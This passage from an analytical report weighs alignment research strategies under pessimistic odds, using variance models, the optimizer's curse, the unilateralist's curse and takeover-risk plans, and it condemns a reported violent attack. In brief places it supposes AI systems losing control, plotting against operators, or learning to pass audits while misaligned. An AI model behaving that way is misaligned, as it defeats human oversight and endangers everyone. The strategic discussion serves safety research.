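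Later experiments supported the theory less well. Houston and Rosenström cite a count of 35 studies in which experimenters changed animals' energy budgets, and only 10 found the predicted switch. They also point out that many animals return to a gamble after a win and leave it after a loss, whereas the theory never predicts leaving because of a loss. Animal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that gambling works in practice. These results don't refute the mathematics, because experimenters may have misjudged what the animals had evolved to expect.

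In the model, the bird should gamble because it needs a certain amount of food by a certain time and expects to fall short. Low reserves alone are not enough, since a bird with low reserves and a long day of good feeding ahead should play it safe. Houston and Rosenström reject the broader claim that anyone far from a goal should take risks. A reviewer of Caraco's paper suggested that birds in a permanently poor environment might do better to cut their energy needs than to gamble for more food. The halt that MIRI now argues for would change the problem in a similar way, by giving researchers more time to reach the threshold.

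### Races against a leader

In a race between two companies, the threshold the laggard must pass is the leader's position, which moves. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, analysed a contest in which each player can change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. They proved that an equilibrium exists in which patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, had found conditions under which the same pattern appears in a research race, and presented it as a formal version of the intuition from sport that the laggard has nothing to lose.

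In Anderson and Cabral's contest, taking risks doesn't reduce expected progress. The harder question is how much expected progress a laggard should sacrifice when it does, and Cabral (2000) comes closer to answering it in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*. He imagined two laboratories that each choose a ceramic for making a better superconductor. If both choose the same material, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore has a reason to pick a different material, even a slightly less promising one. It does so often enough that the leader's advantage grows on average, although the laggard is acting sensibly. But this result holds only when the materials are almost equally promising, because if one is much better, both laboratories choose it.

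*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models two contestants who pay a continuing cost to compete for a prize. Each can make steady progress or take a risky action whose average return may be lower. The contestant who is behind always takes the risky action, however low its average return, until the gap becomes so large that they drop out. The gap at which they drop out grows without limit as the prize grows relative to the cost of competing, so a contestant playing for everyone's survival would almost never quit.

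One likely reason for the difference is that Liu's follower can leave, which limits the damage from a failed gamble, whereas Cabral's laggard has to stay in the race and keeps suffering from any ground it loses. Safe play is also useless to the follower in Liu's basic model, because only the contestant in front can win at any moment. Both advance at the same steady rate, so a follower who plays safe stays just as far behind.

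Alignment researchers would have to rely on high-variance bets if incremental work only kept pace with the difficulty of aligning more capable systems. If incremental work instead closes the gap, even slowly, they have another way to succeed, and some bets are not worth taking.

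## Where the case for variance breaks down

In the threshold model, a researcher who starts with a 0.1% chance of success has little to lose by gambling, at most 0.1 percentage points. But the model assumes that the researcher knows the odds of the bet and nobody else is placing bets that could ruin everyone.

### Bets that make things worse

A failed project can leave humanity worse off. It might teach people how to build more capable AI, use up goodwill, or occupy people who would otherwise do something more useful.

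Suppose a long shot has a 1% chance of raising humanity's chance of success to 30%, as before, but also a 5% chance of halving the existing chance. Otherwise it changes nothing.

| Starting chance | Expected gain (percentage points) | Expected loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The loss exceeds the gain once the starting chance of success rises above about 8.6%. At a starting chance of 0.1%, the gain is about 120 times the loss, and the loss would outweigh the gain only if the long shot's chance of working were below about 1 in 12,000.

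By their own estimates, the people most convinced of doom have the least reason to worry about doing damage, but other people would also have to live with the results. Someone who agrees with the median survey respondent that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding doom would expect the same project to lower that chance by 2.25 percentage points, and would gain nothing from a theory that offers a 30% chance.

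The table also treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's 2022 post argued that a partly successful attempt at alignment could be worse, because it might produce an AI that keeps people alive in terrible conditions. Measuring progress by the log odds of survival misses this danger, since any survival counts as a success.

Yudkowsky's own worry about harmful research was mostly that it would shorten the time left before AGI. In the 2021 chat he described that time as a common resource that AI researchers have an incentive to use up. Publishing earns them status and higher salaries, but it also helps competitors. Announcing a result helps them least, explaining how to get it helps more, and releasing the code and then the trained model helps more still. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries private without losing pay or promotion. He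 argued that even an alignment breakthrough would take time to apply, and that if all the earlier steps towards AGI were already public, a competitor might need only three more months to build a dangerous system.

He was talking about AI research in general, but safety research can also shorten the time left to solve alignment. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* says that a finding in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might directly suggest a better design or motivate someone else's work on capabilities. It points to two capabilities papers that cited research on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. But it says that no attempt to make a network more interpretable was known to have also made it more capable.

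*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a design from December 2022 that was inspired by interpretability work and could handle longer texts than the standard design. One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had made it into the leading models. The commenter still didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything, because a single advance that lasted could have a very large effect. So the harm is plausible, but these examples don't show that it has been large.

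Goodwill is harder to measure. When a participant in the 2021 chat suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky answered that this might gain three months but lose a tremendous amount of goodwill. Officials might also use the fear to argue for building AGI first. He has since argued publicly for an international ban, but he has a specific treaty in mind, and he had complained that the fear campaign lacked one.

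### Why the best-looking long shot disappoints

The calculations so far take the long shot's 1% chance of working as given. In practice, a researcher estimates how promising several ideas are and picks the one that looks best. The estimate for the chosen idea is then too high on average, even if the researcher has no bias towards any particular idea. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

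*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their basic example. Three options have the same true value, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With four options the excess is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

The option with the highest estimate (the favourite) has an estimate at least as high as the best option's, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the favourite's averages zero or more.

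Estimates of tiny probabilities can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it makes sense to measure their errors in powers of ten. Suppose a researcher considers ten long shots that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and the errors in the researcher's estimates have a standard deviation of one power of ten. The researcher will typically overestimate the best-looking one by 1.54 powers of ten, or a factor of about 35, and so give it a 3.5% chance. In the example at the start of the report, a long shot with a 3.5% chance of working would raise humanity's overall chance from 0.1% to about 1.1%, compared with 0.2% for the incremental project. But this long shot's true chance of working is only 0.1%, so the incremental project is the better choice.

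The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give new figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. (Their original paper had put this at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

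*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem with choosing the option that looks best is excessive optimism about its result, and that it may still be the right option to pick. That is reassuring when all the estimates are equally reliable, but it doesn't help much when comparing long shots with incremental work, because estimates for the long shots are much less reliable.

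In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a similar choice between charities. The true effects of all 30 charities came from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. A donor who instead chose the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

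Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior guess and move only part of the way from it towards the new estimate. The fraction to move is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

where the two σs are the standard deviations of the errors and of the true values. In titotal's model the fraction is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative charity must therefore look four times as good as a grounded one to deserve the same money.

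Defenders of long shots could reply that titotal gave both groups the same range of true values, whereas a breakthrough in theory might be worth far more than any incremental project. The formula allows for this, since the speculative options' fraction would also be 0.8 if their true values had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100. Alignment researchers can't tell which figure applies to them, because nobody has yet compared forecasts for alignment long shots with whether they aligned a superintelligence.

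### When 40% means zero

Yudkowsky would discount speculative ideas much more heavily. In his 2022 post he wrote that if something seems 40% likely to work in a complicated, untested domain, it has a 0% chance in real life. Even a clever scheme that he thought would definitely work in theory might have about a 50% chance. He expects alignment to resemble rocket design or computer security, only worse. Things go wrong in unforeseen ways, the target is small, and nobody can fully test the system before relying on it.

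He gave no data for these figures, and the optimizer's curse alone doesn't produce them. With a prior guess near zero, titotal's fraction for speculative charities would reduce 40% to 8%. His figures also don't fit the idea that every scheme faces the same hidden problems. If ten hidden problems each had an even chance of ruining a scheme, an apparent 40% chance of success would fall to 0.04%, but an apparent 100% chance would fall to 0.1% rather than his 50%.

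The two figures make more sense if visible weaknesses are a sign of hidden ones. A designer who already sees a 60% chance of failure probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to notice the other ways the design could fail. In the earlier dialogue, Mr Topaz, the head of the drone company, gives a poor answer about one kind of attack, which suggests that he has missed many others. On this reading, the rule is plausible for finished schemes in security-like domains, although the exact figures are guesses.

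If the rule applied to everything, it would also exclude foundational research, since no theorist puts the chance of solving a central part of alignment near 40%. But a theorist can start a project without claiming to have a scheme that works. The 1% in the example is the chance of finding a good enough theory, and other people can check a theorem before anybody relies on it. Ladish makes a related point about "playing to your outs", which means looking for realistic routes to success from a bad position. Ladish says this could mean spending most of one's time searching for strategies that might work, and that it doesn't mean assuming one unlikely scheme will.

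Yudkowsky's discount does apply later, when somebody uses the theory to build a real system. The long shot in the example gives humanity a 30% chance if it succeeds. By his figures, a 30% chance would require a theory that makes a design look almost certain to work, because a design that looked 40% likely to work would add nothing. The discount therefore raises the standard for foundational research, but it also weakens the case for half-understood schemes, the main alternative to better theory.

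### When any single loss is fatal

A gamble that is acceptable once can be disastrous if many people take it. If ten independent groups each run a 10% risk of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The same calculation can also be a reason to make many attempts. If ten independent research projects each have a 10% chance of solving the whole problem, and failure does no harm, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Independent attempts are a good idea when one success is enough, unless even a single failure would be unacceptable.

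In the forum discussion that compared humanity to a failing start-up, a commenter gave the example of an AI company that takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing control of its system and a 10% chance of gaining the tools to prevent anyone else from causing a disaster. For someone who thinks humanity otherwise has a 0.1% chance, one such bet improves the odds a hundredfold. But if three companies take the bet independently and at the same time, the chance that none of them loses control is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, the same as the pessimist's original estimate. The strategy therefore needs coordination, so that only one group takes the bet.

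Yudkowsky expected something similar to happen without anyone meaning to gamble. In the 2021 chat he imagined several groups, each with a system that would become lethal if given enough extra computing power. He thought that even if the first three held back, the fourth would go ahead.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each launch an initiative alone, and each acts on their own judgement, it will be launched more often than is best, even if they all want the common good. This happens because the most optimistic person effectively makes the decision. Suppose an initiative has a true value of −1, and ten groups estimate that value independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each group has a 16% chance of mistaking the initiative for a good idea, but the chance that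 at least one group will is 82%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is fair for most inventions and reforms, but weaker for bets that could kill everyone, because the historical record can only contain gambles that humanity survived.

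### Desperate measures

A low enough estimate of humanity's chances can also seem to justify almost anything. A commenter on the 2022 post asked about Hail Mary strategies that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky guessed that those strategies had significant downsides, and said he was more cheerful about ones that "don't explode when the passes fail".

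One participant in that thread was willing to break ordinary moral rules to improve the odds of success by about 1 in 100,000. They argued that dignity exists only in human minds, so it is worth nothing if humanity goes extinct. Another participant replied that people usually misjudge such small effects and often mistake harm for help.

The numbers support this reply. An increase of 1 in 100,000 is 0.001 percentage points. If humanity's existing chance is 0.1%, an act that reduces that chance by one part in a hundred cancels the gain. Nobody can predict the side effects of a crime or a public lie that precisely.

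Yudkowsky's main answer was that such acts wouldn't save anyone. When the discussion turned to buying a few more years, he asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everyone die anyway. He thought such acts would also hurt the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for a miracle. He argued similarly against lying to keep the public calm or attract supporters. If good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they won't be able to coordinate when real hope appears.

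The issue became less hypothetical on 10 April 2026, when somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon. The suspect had repeatedly warned that AI could "lead to human extinction" (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*). The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack, and its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had no role in the group.

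Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack, argues that violence by individuals couldn't stop superintelligence even if it went as planned. A company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used, and if one researcher disappeared, someone else would make a similar discovery a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would therefore delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. He adds that desperation doesn't make violence work, any more than it would let a parent cure a child's cancer by killing puppies.

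He also says violence turns the public and politicians against a cause, and that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Some commenters disputed this. One pointed to the American Revolution, and to former members of the Weathermen, a violent American radical group, who now have prestigious jobs. Another, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. The argument that violence wouldn't stop AI is stronger, because it depends on how replaceable people and companies are in this industry.

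The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also thinks violence is ineffective but says it would be immoral even if it worked. The moral objection matters because a desperate person who hears only that violence doesn't work may believe their own plan is the exception. Yudkowsky doesn't rely only on consequences either. When people asked whether he would approve of terrorism that did work, he denied having said he would and pointed to an older essay on why people shouldn't let ends justify means.

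He does support force when states use it predictably under a law that applies everywhere. His proposed treaty would gather the specialised chips for training and running large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. If a country built an illegal datacentre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He accepts this even for nuclear-armed North Korea, although he doubts it would retaliate with nuclear weapons. This would still be a dangerous gamble, but governments would announce the rules in advance, and people could avoid the penalty by obeying them.

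### What a failed project leaves behind

A mathematician might spend three years looking for a goal that would make a capable agent accept shutdown, and find nothing. The field would lose whatever else that person could have done, but other researchers might learn which approaches to avoid. Nobody outside the field would be in danger, and the mathematician's employer could have ended the project at any time.

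The same project becomes harder to undo if it produces something useful. Once the mathematician publishes a result that also helps people build more capable AI, nobody can withdraw it. If a company then relies on the result to control a system that could overpower its operators, a mistake might be fatal. Publishing the result and relying on it are separate decisions from starting the research, and people can make them later, with more evidence. Someone can therefore support a project with a 1% chance of success without agreeing to publish or use whatever it finds.

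In 2021 Yudkowsky wanted small teams of vetted researchers to work on unpublished projects inside the AI companies, which would avoid shortening the time left to solve alignment. But keeping results private would leave fewer people to check whether an idea is as good as its inventors believe, and the optimizer's curse suggests that it often isn't.

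## Which possible futures to plan for

If alignment is impossible, every alignment project is equally useless, so a researcher loses nothing by picking the one that would help most if alignment is possible. This is the sound part of a common argument for acting as if humanity can succeed. Let *w* stand for each way the world might be. The chance of survival with project *a* is

$$P(\text{survival} \mid a) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{survival} \mid a, w)$$

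Hopeless worlds add zero to every research project's expected value, so they can't change which project is best. They do matter when the alternative isn't research. Someone choosing between ten years of alignment work and ten easier years with their family should count the hopeless worlds, because the family would benefit from the easier years in those worlds too.

People often stretch the argument to justify a particular plan. In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary reader has a clever plan for saving the world and proposes acting as if it will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky rejects this. The reader's premise is true only if there is no other way to survive, which nobody is in a position to know. If there are other ways, the plan takes people and money away from them.

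### How hopeful assumptions accumulate

Amber, the investor in MIRI's 2017 dialogue about the drone company, suggests that she might assume Coral's bad news is false. She reasons that if the news is true she will probably lose anyway, so any victory must come in a world where it is false. When Coral asks whether she says this often, Amber replies that she does whenever winning looks unlikely enough. Coral could perhaps accept one such assumption in a lifetime, but expects that making them habitually would soon reduce the probability of the world Amber imagines to almost nothing.

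For example, if Amber makes five independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Each assumption looks like a tolerable gamble when she makes it, but she ends up planning for a world that is almost certainly not the real one.

Yudkowsky repeated the objection in 2022 and added that even if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such assumption. That limit is only a rule of thumb, since two independent assumptions that are each 50% likely have a 25% chance of both being true, which is better than a single assumption at 20%. More usefully, he observed that people who reason this way usually don't keep count of their assumptions.

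*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes another drawback. A person's beliefs are connected, so a false one leads to errors in others. A researcher who assumes that AI companies will slow down when warned might also expect an extra year for research and see less need for regulation.

Hopeful assumptions can help make themselves true when other people's expectations partly determine the result. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky passes on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that gloom about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky therefore urges developers who would rather cooperate to do so, despite his own low expectations. This reasoning doesn't extend to a mathematical theory of agents, because its truth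 doesn't depend on what researchers expect.

### Preparing for an unforeseen surprise

Yudkowsky also argued that the assumption approach misjudges what a surviving world would look like. He thought people in such a world would have kept trying to improve their real, terrible position until something turned out easier than expected, and would then have had the resources and sanity to use it. He called this kind of surprise a "miracle", or positive model violation. One reader compared it to winning a lottery without buying a ticket. Winning with a ticket is a surprise, but winning without one means the winner misunderstood how the lottery works.

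Some such surprise is more likely than any particular one, which is a reason to prepare broadly. For example, there might be ten possible surprises, each with a 0.5% chance, of which at most one can happen. A project designed for one of them might give humanity a 50% chance of survival if that one happens and do nothing otherwise, which adds 0.25 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A general capability that gives humanity only a 10% chance, whichever surprise happens, adds 0.5 points. The specialised project would be better if one surprise were much more likely than the others, or if the general capability gave less than a 5% chance.

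Yudkowsky gave an example of general preparation in the 2021 chat. He thought people in any world where they got a miracle would plausibly need closed research projects, like the ones he wanted inside AI companies. As far as he knew, nobody could yet run a large one, so he wanted to build that ability immediately, although he wasn't sure how.

He did not expect many miracles. In 2022 he wrote that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner rather than flying further on less fuel. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, once asked him whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was above or below 10%. He said it was below, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

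Christiano agreed that broad preparation is often better than betting on one particular surprise. He thought that people who reason "if there's a chance, it has to be X" very often doom themselves at the start. He was far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, so his agreement suggests that the advice doesn't depend on believing that doom is nearly certain.

The advice doesn't specify which research counts as preparation. One commenter suggested favouring ideas that would help in many scenarios or, failing that, ideas that need only one miracle, and an unusually likely one. A long shot in basic theory could pass this test, provided its success didn't also require a cooperative government, a slow competitor or a lucky fact about neural networks.

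### Playing to one's outs

Ladish borrowed an alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win the game, which players call "outs", and plan for drawing one, because a player who only limits the damage usually loses anyway. Suppose the opponent will win next turn, and two of the 40 cards left in the player's deck would win the game before then. The player has a 5% chance of drawing one of them, and should avoid any move that would make those two cards useless.

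Ladish regarded this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. Planning for an unlikely card sounds a lot like the reasoning that Yudkowsky rejected, but Ladish distinguished a "comfortable improbability" from something that has to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and Ladish thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

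If a plan needs four independent steps to succeed and each has a 10% chance, the plan has a 0.01% chance overall. Work that doubles the chance of one step also doubles the chance of the whole plan, to 0.02%, and the researcher doesn't have to believe that the other three steps will succeed. Treating those steps as already done would mean assuming something convenient but unlikely, for example by designing a safety test that is useful only if a company agrees to wait five years for the results.

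In practice, it is hard to identify steps that every successful plan needs. For example, a plan to check AI systems before release needs a reliable way to detect goals that their makers didn't intend, but this is unnecessary if AI development stops permanently or if ordinary training happens to produce the intended goals. A theory of agents that accept shutdown is also unnecessary in those two cases. Hardly any technical result is necessary for every route to survival, so a strict version of Ladish's test would exclude nearly all research.

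Requiring only that a step be necessary for some plan would exclude almost nothing, because a person can invent a plan full of hopeful assumptions and truthfully say that their project is necessary for it. It makes more sense to ask how many different routes would use the result, and how likely each route's other requirements are to be met.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies similar reasoning to Google's safety plan, which its author considers the best from any leading AI company. The plan fails if any of at least eight conditions fails. Even if each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The author likes one condition better than the rest because it can be met in several ways. Google plans to use an AI system to help align later ones, which can work if people can align the helper, if they can easily spot misalignment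 in it, or if the helper doesn't need to be aligned. If these three alternatives were independent and each had a 50% chance, there would be an 88% chance that at least one holds. A researcher can therefore favor work that adds an alternative to a plan over work that adds another requirement.

The phrase "playing to your outs" soon lost Ladish's distinction. About a year later, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, in *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, used it to mean acting as if alignment is easy because humanity is doomed if it isn't. Leake thought acting this way was a mistake. A commenter said this use of the phrase was exactly why they had opposed the phrase.

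Card players can also count their outs, since they know what is in the deck. One reader of Ladish's post warned that people would overlook most of their outs, and might ruin some of those while pursuing the few they had noticed. Another suggested that the next few turns might simply be less bad than expected, which would itself be an out. A player who took desperate risks would then lose a game that ordinary good play could have won. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, admitted to not knowing of any, and was instead working on things that an out might require. In practice, this is close to Yudkowsky's idea of general preparation.

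### When a near-zero average hides a better chance

Someone who gives humanity a 0.3% chance can still believe that the chance depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a graph by Olah to show a range of possible difficulties. At the easy end, developers would only have to train away bad behaviour that they can readily detect. A pessimist might think this case very unlikely and still give it some weight.

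The table shows an invented example with two kinds of world. The last two rows show the effect of a project that adds one bit in both worlds, doubling the odds of success in each.

| | Harder worlds | Easier worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of success there | 0.01% | 30% |
| Contribution to the overall chance (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Chance of success there after one more bit | 0.02% | 46% |
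| Added to the overall chance (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The overall chance is 0.31%, and the extra bit raises it to 0.48%. About 94% of the gain comes from the easier worlds, even though the researcher gives them only a 1% chance. A project that helps only in those worlds is therefore almost as good as one that helps everywhere. One that helps only in the harder worlds has to help a great deal to compete.

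This changes the case for variance. In the threshold model, a small increase in the spread of results is worth *d* times as much as an equal increase in average progress, where *d* is the shortfall in standard deviations. If every possible world had a 0.31% chance, *d* would be 2.7. With two kinds of world, and the same spread in both, the exchange rate becomes a weighted average of the two shortfalls:

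$$\frac{\sum_w P(w)\,\varphi(d_w)\,d_w}{\sum_w P(w)\,\varphi(d_w)}$$

The harder worlds are 3.7 standard deviations short and the easier ones 0.5. The easier worlds get about nine times as much weight because a little progress is much more likely to make a difference there. The weighted average is 0.85 standard deviations, so slightly riskier research is no longer better than slightly more productive research.

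A large breakthrough is different. If the whole field could double its spread of results, the overall chance of success would rise to 3.5%, and nearly all of the gain would come from the harder worlds. That is a big improvement, though the same change would raise the chance to 8.6% if every world started at 0.31%.

The long shot from the start of the report, with its 1% chance of raising humanity's prospects to 30%, also remains valuable in the harder worlds if that 1% applies there. It adds 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for the one-bit project. But its chance of working probably depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose it has a 50% chance in the easier worlds and a 0.5% chance in the harder ones, which still averages 1%. In the easier worlds it adds nothing, because humanity already has a 30% chance there. In the harder ones it adds only 0.15 points, slightly less than the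 one-bit project. A pessimist choosing a long shot should therefore ask how likely it is to work if alignment is as hard as they believe.

A researcher who gives extra weight to the worlds where work makes a difference still expects failure 99.7% of the time. That expectation affects other decisions, such as whether to support a government halt to AI development. Suppose a halt would give humanity a 5% chance in either kind of world. Someone who keeps both kinds in mind compares 5% with 0.31% and supports the halt. Someone who assumes that the world is an easier one compares 5% with 30% and opposes it.

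Leake also considered both possibilities. Leake multiplied the probability that alignment is hard by how much good a person could do in that case, then compared the result with the same product for easy alignment. Leake concluded that hard alignment was likely enough, and the research plan for it workable enough, to make it the better case to work on. Someone who agreed about the probability but thought the plan hopeless would reach the opposite conclusion. Several commenters instead disputed the probability. One thought recent training methods had made the hard view look increasingly false, and another replied that nobody had direct evidence of how those methods would affect AI agents.

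Leake also pointed out that the difficulty of alignment is the same in every timeline. The 1% in the table is the researcher's uncertainty about that difficulty, not a fixed share of futures in which work on the easier case is sure to succeed. If alignment turns out to be hard, everyone who prepared only for the easier case will fail.

### Succeeding partly by luck

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks the easier worlds deserve much more than 1%. In 2023 he argued that humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities concerned with the problem stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. In his view, humanity is already above the flat bottom of the logistic curve, so every bit of improvement helps.

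His optimistic story begins with AI systems at roughly human level, which he thought would plausibly be easy to align. Their training text might teach them the human concept of doing what a supervisor intends, and they might then need only a little reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to act on it. Some simple precautions could also work, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous. If people could align these systems with little effort, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned ones could then help align their successors, which is a harder problem, or demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to act.

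Karnofsky admitted that the story was vague. It relied partly on the leading models of the time having received very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has, since developers now use a great deal of it. He also considered three objections: that AI might shoot past human level too quickly, that capable systems might inevitably have ambitious goals of their own, and that a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If the three were independent and each 40% likely, there would be a 22% chance that none is right, which is consistent with his conclusion but not very reassuring.

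He thought the burden of proof was on people who are confident of doom, because a takeover is a fairly specific event. A commenter replied that inventors of powerful technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the consequences. The commenter added that a good outcome would require people to control this technology far better than they controlled earlier ones, which would make the good outcome the specific event.

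If Karnofsky is right, incremental work is the better choice. At a 10% chance, extra spread is worth only slightly more than extra average progress, and people can help in many ways that don't need a breakthrough. Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. He suspected that some people believe only a miracle can help because they would rather do or fund revolutionary research than deal with public relations. That may be true of some of them, but their motives aren't evidence about the odds of success.

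Anthropic has described a research routine that fits this outlook. Developers audit a model in many ways during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the rough cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable. Repeated failure would suggest that alignment is hard, which could also help people decide how much weight to give the harder worlds. The routine would be less informative if repeated attempts merely made the model good at passing audits.

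### Plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to do. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His plans range from A, which requires the most political will, to E, which involves almost no effort.

| Plan | Who makes safety a priority | What this provides |
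|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside an AI company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If avoiding a takeover counts as success, even Plan E gives humanity a 25% chance, which is 250 times the pessimist's 1 in 1,000. Moving from Plan E to Plan A raises the log-odds of success by 5.3 bits, more than the pessimistic Yudkowsky expected from a handful of successful projects. Zvi mentions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI developments in 2025, but forecasts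 for one year don't test estimates of takeover risk.

These figures give little reason to seek variance for its own sake. At a 25% chance of success, a small increase in spread is worth about two thirds of an equal increase in average progress, and at 93% it lowers that chance. Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly try to improve the outcome under Plans C and D. This favours research that a company can apply within months, or that a small team can do with limited computing power. It also makes the people inside AI companies especially important. Under Plan E, he would focus on increasing political will, since better techniques don't help much if nobody uses them.

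Each plan has its own assumptions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists some of Plan C's, including that a responsible company is in the lead and that its managers would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Preparing research for such a company is reasonable, but relying on the company to exist would mean making one of Amber's assumptions.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a detailed 2026 version of the most ambitious plan. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all existing ones, so that neither would have to trust the other. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the objection that if such a deal collapsed, the race afterward would be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. Its author doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk, and expects knowing how to align AI systems would also matter.

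Someone much more pessimistic than Greenblatt could use his approach with different numbers and reach a different conclusion about research. Suppose a person thinks a ten-year slowdown has a 2% chance of happening and would give humanity a 10% chance of success, compared with 0.01% otherwise. The overall chance is 0.21%, and about 94% of the value of an extra bit lies in the slowdown. The best preparation might then be basic theory, because it is one of the few kinds of work that could need ten years. A pessimist who puts the same hope in alignment being easy should prefer practical work on current systems, even though both give humanity almost the same chance.

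## Agent theory as a set of long-shot bets

Many pessimists favour agent theory because they expect a kind of failure that other alignment work doesn't address. In this failure, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn", an AI system behaves well during training, then becomes much more capable across many fields at once, and the good behaviour doesn't carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people instincts that led them to have children, and those instincts worked until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

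A method developers tuned on today's systems could fail in the same way when they need it most. More training might not fix it, because the new abilities might not come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and Soares expects something similar of AI. People who share this worry therefore value a theory that doesn't depend on how a mind was built.

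### Soares's test

In July 2022, Soares reviewed the field's proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He asked whether each one would help solve this central difficulty if it achieved its stated goals, so a proposal could pass his test even if he thought it would almost certainly fail to achieve them.

A truthful AI system could tell its operators if it was plotting against them, but Soares saw nothing in the idea of training systems to be truthful that would make their truthfulness survive the left turn. He thought nobody knew how to keep a highly capable system pursuing even a much simpler goal, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

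| Soares's verdict | Number of approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
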